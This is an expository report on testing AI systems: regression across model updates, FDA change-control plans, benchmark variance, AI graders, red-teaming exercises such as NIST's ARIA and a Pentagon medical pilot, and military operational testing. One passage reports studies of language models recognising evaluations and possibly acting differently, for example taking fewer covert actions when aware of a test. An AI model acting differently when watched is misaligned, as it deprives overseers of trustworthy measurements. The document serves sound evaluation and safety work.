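The fall from 90 to 75 is unlikely to be luck, even with only a hundred bridges. Both versions labelled the same images, so only those where one was right and the other wrong help to compare them. The old version got ten bridges wrong. Even if the new one got all ten right, it must have got 25 wrong that the old one got right. If the two versions were equally good on bridges, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur less than 1% of the time. The improvement in the average is less certain, because equally good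 versions would produce a gain of this size at least 4% of the time.

Real updates also break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open language models. They had each model always choose the most probable next piece of text, so that chance could not change an answer. On one set of programming problems, the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems in the comparison that the older versions had solved, depending on the model. On a larger set, they failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 that the older versions had solved.

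Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new version, that could be used to send risky cases back to the old one. Some signs helped, but none was best for every task and update, so the agency can't rely on such a filter to make a bad update safe.

Behaviour can also disappear in one release and return in the next. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models kept the small tests that programmers embed in Python code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. Someone who tested only the first and last of these versions would have missed the change in Haiku 3.5.

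*CASPER* (2026) supports judging language models by "slices", groups of similar cases on which the model should do about equally well. One wrong answer may be chance, and an overall score can hide poor results in one group. Chishti and colleagues propose setting a separate limit for each group and blocking any update that misses one until somebody has reviewed the update. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests but produce correctly formatted data every time, because another program has to read it. They say they chose the limits in their own trial by intuition.

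### What should trigger a retest

The agency should decide in advance which changes require a new test, and what to repeat after each.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | The company replaces the model | The protected test, silent run and staged release |
| New data source | The agency buys drones with another camera | A test on photographs from that camera, with depths measured on site |
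| New user group | Volunteers without the two-day course use the map | The trial with users; the model's own scores still hold |
| New task | Planners want to choose camp sites | A new purpose, test set and pass mark |
| Incident | A truck drives into water on a road marked open | A test on similar cases, which then join the protected set |

The customer can cause a regression even if the vendor changes nothing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to the model, the instructions, how the system ranks documents, or a large part of the document collection. The tests would include important everyday tasks and past failures. Testers would compare the results with earlier ones and look for new factual errors or leaked private data rather than changes in wording.

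Some institutions also require tests when nothing seems to have changed. *Statement 38* of the Australian government's AI standard requires agencies to test periodically after deployment. Helsedirektoratet wants regular security tests even for an unchanged system, because these tests can reveal newly discovered weaknesses or unauthorised changes. A periodic accuracy test of an unchanged flood model needs recent photographs, because the model will get the same score on the old ones.

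### Changes agreed in advance

American makers of medical devices must generally apply to the FDA again before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applying each time is slow for software that a company wants to retrain every few months. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them in its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued as FDA (2025).

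A plan has three parts: a list of the changes, a description of how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together. The second part must set the pass marks in advance and explain how the maker will keep the test data away from its developers. The FDA also asks how the maker will check high-risk groups of patients and make sure that a gain in one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another.

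The maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the maker compared it only with the previous version and allowed a drop of one percentage point each time, five updates could lower performance by five points. When a version misses its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and may not release that version unless an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan and the version passes a new test.

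In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original. The maker can release a retrained version to hospitals if it meets both conditions. The maker then finds that another version can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability would require a new application, because the plan contained no tests for prediction.

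Even a change on the agreed list can fall outside the plan. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one it had agreed, so it must apply again. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which is illegal.

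The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published similar principles in August. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) keeps changes within the device's original intended purpose and calls for pass marks that are clinically meaningful as well as statistically sound. It notes that some countries may not accept such plans. Under such a plan, the flood vendor could retrain the model on brown water without asking permission. A 90% limit for bridges would stop the update described above, and using the model for camp sites would need a new application.

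Few devices seem to have a plan so far. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* gives an undated count of around 107 that do. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 US authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. The two counts may be from different dates, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable share.

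These plans suit makers that control their own models. If a device relies on another company's general-purpose model, its maker can't promise how that model will change. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on regulating devices that use generative AI. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), the agency raised the possibility that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. A maker could reasonably insist on a fixed version of the underlying model, or at least a contract that guarantees notice of changes.

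### How well test scores predict performance in use

Careful retesting is useful only if the scores reflect how the system performs in real work. Rao and colleagues cite earlier findings that even very thorough testing doesn't always predict how models perform in use. Few published experiments seem to compare the same system's test scores with its results in daily use. The study of phone-location models in the German mines comes close, though researchers, not ordinary users, carried the phones.

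The evidence is better on how far a score for one kind of work applies to another. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 9,218 runs of 42 models on text tasks and on tasks that also involve other media. The models' ranking changed with the kind of work, so the model that ranks first overall may be a poor choice for a buyer's own task.

Scores also vary between runs when nobody has changed anything. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) gave 24 models 750 tasks that required them to use outside software tools. Its measure, pass^3, credits a task only if the model succeeds on all three attempts. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. A score of 51% could come from a model that succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or from one that always solves about half the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, users can learn which tasks to avoid.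 The tester should therefore report results for each task as well as the total.

Chishti and colleagues saw the same variation in a small manual trial of seven Claude models, in which they ran each of 25 prompts three to five times. Some prompts produced a reply that met every requirement on one run and a reply that failed on the next. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign that the vendor had changed the model without announcing it. It could also have been chance, since a model that fails a task 20% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. Before blaming an update, the agency should run the old version twice to see how much its score varies without one.

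Testers often use an AI grader to judge a chat assistant's replies, and the grader's mistakes are another source of error. Suppose the grader accepts a quarter of wrong replies and never rejects a right one. If the assistant's true accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, its measured accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 81.25%, and it would still meet a pass mark of 80%.

In *OmniStepBench*, an audit compared suspicious passing scores with records of what the models had done and the files they had produced. It removed 143 unsupported passes, about 1.6% of all runs. More may remain among the scores that did not look suspicious. The audit didn't measure the error rate of AI graders separately, so the agency still needs people to regrade a random sample of replies. It should also keep the grader's version fixed while it compares two versions of the assistant.

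Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Depending on the model, the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was 76% to 89%, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test and real prompts differently in their internal activity, so a model may distinguish them without mentioning it.

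Li and colleagues found a flaw in such measurements too. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and differences between the models that produced the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers asked models directly whether they were looking at a test, so the experiment does not show how often models consider this unprompted, or whether they then act differently.

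Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being tested in its written reasoning. It also cites work from 2026 in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks by reasoning models had little effect on what the models did. These results can all be true, since the effect may differ between models and kinds of behaviour. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

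Developers can at least look for tests that a model can easily recognise as tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so on prompts from deployment. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get around Beam's safeguards, so that test was probably the least realistic. Beam's developers warn that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

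The relief agency can reduce the problem for its chat assistant simply by using last season's actual requests as test prompts. A model can't distinguish a repeated request from a live one if everything it receives is identical, including the date, the map and the replies from other software. This is fairly easy to arrange for a single question about a route, but much harder for an agent that can search the web or send messages, because the tester has to imitate everything the agent might interact with.

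## Red-teaming in civilian and military practice

The relief agency's protected test set covers the kinds of mistake that people have already imagined or experienced. To find other kinds, the agency can ask people to try to make its chat assistant send a truck into water. AI developers call this red-teaming, a term that armed forces and computer security teams had long used for something broader.

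### From war games to staged attacks

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which officers used blue pieces for their own side and red ones for the enemy, according to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term when it modelled Soviet behaviour. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions, and the army taught the method to officers at Fort Leavenworth. Such a team can question a plan without staging an attack. For example, it might ask engineers why their route plan assumes that the enemy will leave the bridges standing.

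The US National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s, when independent evaluators imitated attackers to test the security of classified systems. Modern security teams may also send staff deceptive emails or try to walk into the building. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the aim as a realistic test of whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. The army engineers could run such a test by slipping a false flood map into an exercise without warning the route officers. They would measure how long the officers took to notice and what they did next, and the model's accuracy would hardly affect the result.

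### What AI developers mean by it

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In AI, the term now usually means probing a model for harmful or wrong outputs, which developers then use to strengthen its safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists discovering new risks and independent assessment among the purposes of red-teaming, and adds that testers' findings can help in designing automated tests.

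Practitioners still disagree about what kind of problem red-teaming is. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people trained in reinforcement learning, which teaches software by trial and reward, treated it as a problem of exploration. People from language processing treated it as the familiar task of classifying text. Someone exploring may be satisfied with finding one new kind of failure, while someone building a classifier needs many labelled examples, so the agency should say which it wants.

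### An exercise for the flood assistant

Suppose the agency recruits 30 testers, who will each make 100 attempts. Many should be planners, because they know what their colleagues type when tired and working late. Drivers and interpreters will notice wrong roads and misread place names that a programmer would miss, and a few security specialists can look for ways to trick the system deliberately.

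The agency then defines a failure. In a recent exercise, NIST (2025) counted it as a failure if the application released something it should withhold or withheld something it should give. For the flood assistant, a failure could be a route along a road marked blocked, a road that does not exist, or a refusal to suggest a route when one is open. Without such a definition, testers may count harmless replies as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published test. They judged that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

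The instructions given to testers affect red-teaming results almost as much as the choice of model to test. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a request to make the AI "behave badly" to a detailed list of harms in one field. They then ran automated attacks, varying the instructions but not the attacking model. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. An exercise therefore provides little evidence about harms that its instructions left out. The agency could assign half the attempts at random from its list of hazards and let testers choose the rest.

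Testers should record every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, and the agency should fix the number of tries in advance. If a request produces a bad reply 1% of the time, someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because researchers in a well-known experiment had allowed one attack method 392 tries per request and its rival only one, then declared the first more effective. The agency could report both the failure rate per try, which is relevant to a planner who usually asks once, and the chance of a failure within ten tries, which is relevant to an attacker who can keep asking.

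Scoring adds its own errors. Let α be the true share of attempts that succeed, let t be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and let f be the share of good replies that the judge wrongly calls failures. The measured rate is then, on average,

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge grades about 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge flags 90% of the failures (t) and wrongly flags 30% of the acceptable replies (f), so the measured failure rate is 60%. For the second, t is 76% and f is 16%, so the measured rate is 46% and the system looks safer although it is not. The agency already has people regrade a sample of replies, and it should do this separately for each system it compares.

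Finally, the agency turns each confirmed failure into a permanent test. Someone reproduces the failure, writes down the correct reply and rewords the request in several ways. The agency shows the developer some of these versions and withholds the rest, so that a fix that works only for the original wording will not pass. It adds the hidden versions to the protected set and runs them again at every update.

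### NIST's public exercise

NIST followed much of this plan in the pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did, as Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.

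Each of the three tasks had a stated use: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning trips. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A plot twist, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, field testers simply used them, and NIST ran a few scripted prompts. NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst.

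| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but comparisons within a row are informative. Red-teaming gave the worst score only for the trip planner, so ordinary users may experience worse results than a red-team score indicates. The scores combine experts' labels with the testers' own impressions, so they are not failure rates.

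Even experts found failures hard to recognise. In one set of 741 judgements, pooled from all three kinds of testing, annotators found a broken rule in 185 cases and none in 445, and could not decide on the other 111. The tasks are also very different from those in medicine or war. The exercise shows that a public body can recruit hundreds of testers and apply written rules to their results, but not how safe any of these applications would be in more serious work.

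### The Pentagon's medical pilot

The US Defense Department's AI office tried a similar method on a more serious use, military medicine. It worked with Humane Intelligence and the Defense Health Agency under a crowdsourced red-teaming programme, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. More than 200 volunteers took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university.

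Participants in a CDAO generative AI pilot tested three popular language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. The organisers masked the models' identities and, to protect patients' privacy, had participants write fictional cases. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics. Officials declined to say much more about the findings.

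The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook so that its other branches could run their own exercises. Demographic bias is well suited to a permanent test. A tester can submit the same clinical note twice, changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity, and check whether the summary leaves out a symptom in one version.

The pilot's main strength was probably its choice of testers, because clinicians can recognise dangerous advice that sounds plausible to a programmer. Its results are hard to use because the public account does not show how many of the 800 possible problems were real, how serious they were, or which model produced them. Invented cases may also lack the abbreviations, gaps and contradictions of real medical records.

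### What a count of failures means

The department did not publish how many conversations produced those 800 findings, which could have come from 1,000 or 20,000. Calculating a failure rate requires that total, counted in the right unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2. The model produced a harmful reply to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is what matters to users.

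Even a complete record of an exercise does not show how often a system will fail in use. Suppose the agency's testers find 92 failures in their 3,000 attempts, or about 3%. Having noticed early on that the assistant confuses villages that share a name, they spent 900 attempts on such villages. The assistant failed in 90 of those and in only two of the other 2,100. If half a percent of planners' real requests concern such villages, the failure rate in use will be about 0.15%, a twentieth of the rate in the exercise. If an enemy could steer every request towards those villages, the failure rate would be 10%. NIST relies on field testing to learn how often and for whom a system causes harm in regular use.

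A result of no failures is also hard to interpret. Let q₁ be the probability that one exercise finds a failure in a system too dangerous to use, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. After n independent exercises without a finding, the odds that the system is dangerous are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In one of Kaur's examples, testers find something in 90% of dangerous systems (q₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀). If they find nothing in a single exercise, the odds that the system is dangerous are divided by nine, so an agency that began with a 50% suspicion would end with 10%. If q₀ were 85% instead, the suspicion would fall only to 40%. It would fall to 44% if nothing were found by an inexperienced team that exposes a dangerous system one time in five and never faults an acceptable one.

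Kaur found that developers almost never report q₁, so readers can't tell which of these cases applies. The agency could estimate q₁ by planting known faults in a copy of the assistant and counting how many separate teams find one. Here n counts whole exercises, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has completed one trial.

If a system handles a long run of independent prompts without failing, that is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones, and it applies only to inputs like those tested. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

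### The dispute over the word

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the term "red-teaming" as part of their wider complaint about borrowed safety vocabulary. They argue that AI developers probe a model without specifying the context in which an output would be harmful, so the results can't support a safety requirement. They say the proper equivalent in defence testing is boundary testing, also called stress testing, which uses inputs at the edge of what a system should handle. For the flood model, those could be roads under 29, 30 and 31 centimetres of water, or photographs almost six hours old. Each case tests a written limit, so testers know what a failure means. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the safeguards developers build from red-team findings have repeatedly proved brittle.

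Some security specialists share part of this criticism but want to keep the term "red-teaming". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a branch of the older security practice and argues that teams should test whole systems against realistic threats. It criticizes AI teams for often ignoring easier ways to achieve the same result. An enemy who wants a convoy on a flooded road might telephone the planner with a false report instead of attacking the AI. Majumdar and colleagues draw on a still older meaning of red-teaming, challenging assumptions, and would have a team start by asking whether the project needs AI at all.

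Developers reply that red-teaming finds failures nobody had specified. Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, accept that many exercises measure nothing, but say that some are not meant to. An exercise can serve as an "existence proof" that a bad behaviour is possible, and can reveal "unknown unknowns". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's testers aim to imitate real attacks on complete systems rather than test the model alone. A NIST official quoted in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* likewise values red-teaming and field testing for revealing effects "not known ahead of time".

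The developers are right that red-teaming can find problems no requirement covers. Nobody at the relief agency had written a requirement about villages that share a name, so a boundary test would have had no boundary to examine. Once testers have found the problem, the agency can require the assistant to ask which village the planner means, and then test that requirement. But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the original finding can't show whether a system meets a requirement. They also expect boundary tests to reveal unknown failures, so the two methods overlap more than the dispute over the name suggests. Their objection matters most when a company presents red-teaming of a model alone as evidence that a military system is safe.

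### Military and civilian conditions

A medical chatbot will mostly fail by accident, and its attackers often use simpler methods than those in research papers. An army has to expect opponents with money and time, who may obtain a copy of the model and practise on it unobserved. Its testers therefore need to imitate particular enemies and their known methods.

Access to the model depends on who is testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a developer's own teams can examine the model and its training, trusted outside auditors get partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and read the outputs. Sometimes researchers don't get even that, as when Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models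 out. As a large customer, a defence ministry can demand access in a contract. It also knows how its staff use the model, which the developer may be unable to see, as with Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

Secrecy is better justified in military work, because an enemy can exploit a published weakness until someone fixes it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military AI is doubly secret, because companies conceal how they develop their models and armed forces classify how they use them.

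Civilian exercises are not always open either. OpenAI describes its red-teaming in public reports on several models, and NIST published the instructions and questionnaires from its pilot. But in October 2024, the pilot's best performers were invited to a second exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where they attacked systems from four developers. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but the results were never published, reportedly because of political pressure, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

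Testers can publish how they looked for a weakness while keeping the weakness secret. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisations unable to release their instructions should at least describe them, for example by stating which harms the instructions named and whether they defined those harms. The Pentagon could have published the number of attempts in its medical pilot without revealing any prompts.

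## How armed forces test AI before and after fielding

The army engineers would normally put the flood model through both developmental and operational testing before fielding it. In developmental testing, technical staff check the model against its specification, and they can do much of this at a computer. Operational testing requires ordinary soldiers and a realistic mission, usually with other people playing the enemy.

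### From the specification to the mission

A developmental test could use photographs of roads where somebody has measured the water, half of them taken at night. Engineers compare the results with the pass marks in their specification. Testers can run thousands of photographs through the model in an hour, and when it fails, they can look for the cause.

In the operational test, normally trained route officers plan 80 night convoys, 40 with the model and 40 with paper maps and scouts. The vendor's staff stay away, and an opposing team jams radios and lays tarpaulins over some of the roads. If 36 convoys arrive on time with the model and 28 without it, the gain is 20 percentage points, but with so few convoys the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. Operational tests are often this imprecise because each trial occupies a whole unit. They can still reveal problems the specification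 didn't cover, such as a map that takes 20 minutes to load over a field radio.

The US Army was already producing the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which used radar and a computer to track aircraft, when operational tests led Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to cancel it in 1985. The army had spent about $1.8 billion on the gun, and Weinberger judged that further improvements were not worth the cost.

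### American guidance

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, sorts AI testing into four categories. The first is mostly developmental, the middle two cover problems that would not show up in a model's own scores, and the last is operational.

| Category | What testers examine | Question for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model alone, on data with known answers | Does it find 97.5% of blocked stretches at night? |
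| Systems integration | The model with its sensors, networks and other software | Does the map arrive when the radio link is weak? |
| Human-systems integration | How well people understand and use the system | Do route officers notice when the map is wrong? |
| Operational | A unit doing its mission with the whole system | Do convoys arrive despite an opposing team? |

Small losses in each category add up. Suppose the model finds 97.5% of blocked stretches, the map reaches the officers in time 90% of the time, and they heed a correct warning 90% of the time. If these three steps are independent, the officers avoid a blocked stretch only 79% of the time, even though the model has met its specification.

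The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers developmental testing, which it treats as a continuum throughout a system's life. The guidebook doesn't cover the flood map, but it would cover an uncrewed truck that used the map to drive itself. The department says that when no driver is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

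Testers of such a truck would begin with simulation. In a *constructive* test both the truck and the people are simulated, in a *virtual* test real officers direct a simulated truck, and in a *live* test everything is real. Simulation allows thousands of runs, but the results are only as accurate as the model of mud and water, so testers check some of the results against live runs. They can also try the driving software on a cheap *surrogate*, such as a small buggy, before risking a 40-tonne vehicle.

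Two other methods in the guidebook deal with software that nobody can fully inspect. *Cognitive instrumentation* records intermediate results, such as where the software placed the water's edge and which routes it rejected. Testers can then tell whether the truck stopped because of the water or because of a shadow beside it. *Runtime assurance* adds a separate, simpler program that takes over when the truck is about to break a limit, for example by stopping it when a sensor measures more than 50 centimetres of water. Engineers can check the simple program thoroughly, so they need to prove less about the AI. But this protection depends on the depth sensor working correctly, and stopping may itself be dangerous under fire.

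The department also recommends certifying a system task by task, as an army does with a recruit. The truck might first qualify for paved roads in daylight and later for night driving. This fits the idea of an operational design domain well, as long as commanders respect the limits of each certificate. The guidebook is less helpful on teams of humans and autonomous systems, and the department admits that its measures for them "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

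### Directive 3000.09

Stricter rules apply to weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last known to have been revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Testers must show that such a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work.

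Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on American defence legislation, cites a congressional researcher who explains that this does not require manual control. A person may study the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. The head of research must also approve development, and the head of acquisition must also approve fielding. Some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles, are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Since the 2026 defence act, the department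 has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified letter that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration but does not have to include test results.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary until September 3 to update the directive. No revised text appears to have been published by early December. An earlier law requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so the committees might know of a revision that the public has not seen.

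Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's present text does not count software that recommends targets to a person as an autonomous weapon, and the guidebook leaves it out too. This gap matters more than the delay, because a system such as Maven can influence many attacks without being clearly covered by either document.

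Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. If a careful check takes ten minutes, seven people would have to work nonstop for those 24 hours to check them all. An operational test of such a system should measure the reviewers as well as the software, for instance by planting false targets in a list and counting how many the reviewers remove.

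### Legal reviews of weapons

Lawyers also have to examine a new weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

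The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The answers for a rifle hardly change from one battlefield to the next, but for a weapon that recognises its own targets they depend on error rates and on what else is nearby.

Suppose such a weapon recognises 95% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of other trucks for launchers. In a desert with 100 launchers and 100 other trucks, it picks out 95 launchers and one other truck. In a region with 100 launchers and 10,000 other trucks, it picks out 95 launchers and 100 other trucks, so more than half of the vehicles it picks out are not launchers. The weapon and its test scores are the same in both places, but a lawyer might approve it only for the desert.

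Legal reviewers therefore need separate error rates for each kind of setting and each kind of civilian object, and testers have to plan for this from the start. Reviewers also need to know about updates. States have not agreed when retraining turns a weapon into a new one that needs another review, although retraining could easily raise that 1% to 3%. A review before fielding also cannot replace the commander's duty to judge each attack, because the commander knows what is on the road that day.

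### Two American trials

The best-known flight trial of military AI tested software still in development. Engineers from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters that brought the aircraft within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

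The trial showed that software of this kind could fly a real fighter close to another aircraft under human supervision, though officials declined to reveal who won. It gave only a rough idea of how often a pilot would need to step in. Even 21 identical flights without an intervention would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an intervention rate above about 13% of flights. The actual flights differed because the engineers kept changing the software. The pilots were specialists on a test range, and the other aircraft was not trying to confuse the sensors.

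A second series of air force trials, called DASH, was closer to operational use. In 2025 military crews in Las Vegas worked through simulated battle-management problems, such as which aircraft to send against a new threat, with and without AI tools from several teams. In one set of results, the air force reported that the tools produced recommendations up to 90% faster than people. It judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be workable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options that people proposed in about 19 minutes. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said of one round that the algorithm was much quicker than people, but that its plans weren't necessarily all viable.

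The 97% is the best tool's score, so part of it may be luck, as with the best of the flood vendor's 20 variants. If seven tools each had a true accuracy of 90% and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 97%. Luck of this size cannot explain a gap of almost 50 points, so the comparison is still encouraging. But the problems were simulated, and a plan that experts consider valid may fail when the enemy does something unexpected.

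### What is different about military testing

An army may have very few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, whereas hospitals can collect thousands of X-rays. If the army has independent pictures from 12 places and the model finds the launcher in all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence. Testers can add simulated pictures or photograph a replica, but then they have to show that the model performs similarly on pictures of the real launcher. Weather makes the shortage worse. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in one US corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. An overall score would hide the poor result in snow if few of the test pictures showed snow.

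The second difference is deception. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot's software to detect Marines as they walked around. On the seventh day, eight Marines had to approach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A robot that detected a third of such attempts would miss eight independent ones in a row only 4% of the time. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so their attempts were not all independent, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation.

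The result shows how much a test depends on letting the opposing side invent its own methods. If the engineers had added somersaults to the training data, the next squad would presumably have tried something else. A civilian hospital seldom has to worry that patients will try to deceive its AI systems. The test involved one prototype after a few days of training, so it does not show how well today's systems detect people.

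Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking a test, and it can also leave another unit without permission to read about a failure it is about to repeat.

Many military systems also run on networks cut off from the internet, where testers cannot use online grading services. But this isolation keeps the model's version fixed, so testers know which version they have tested.

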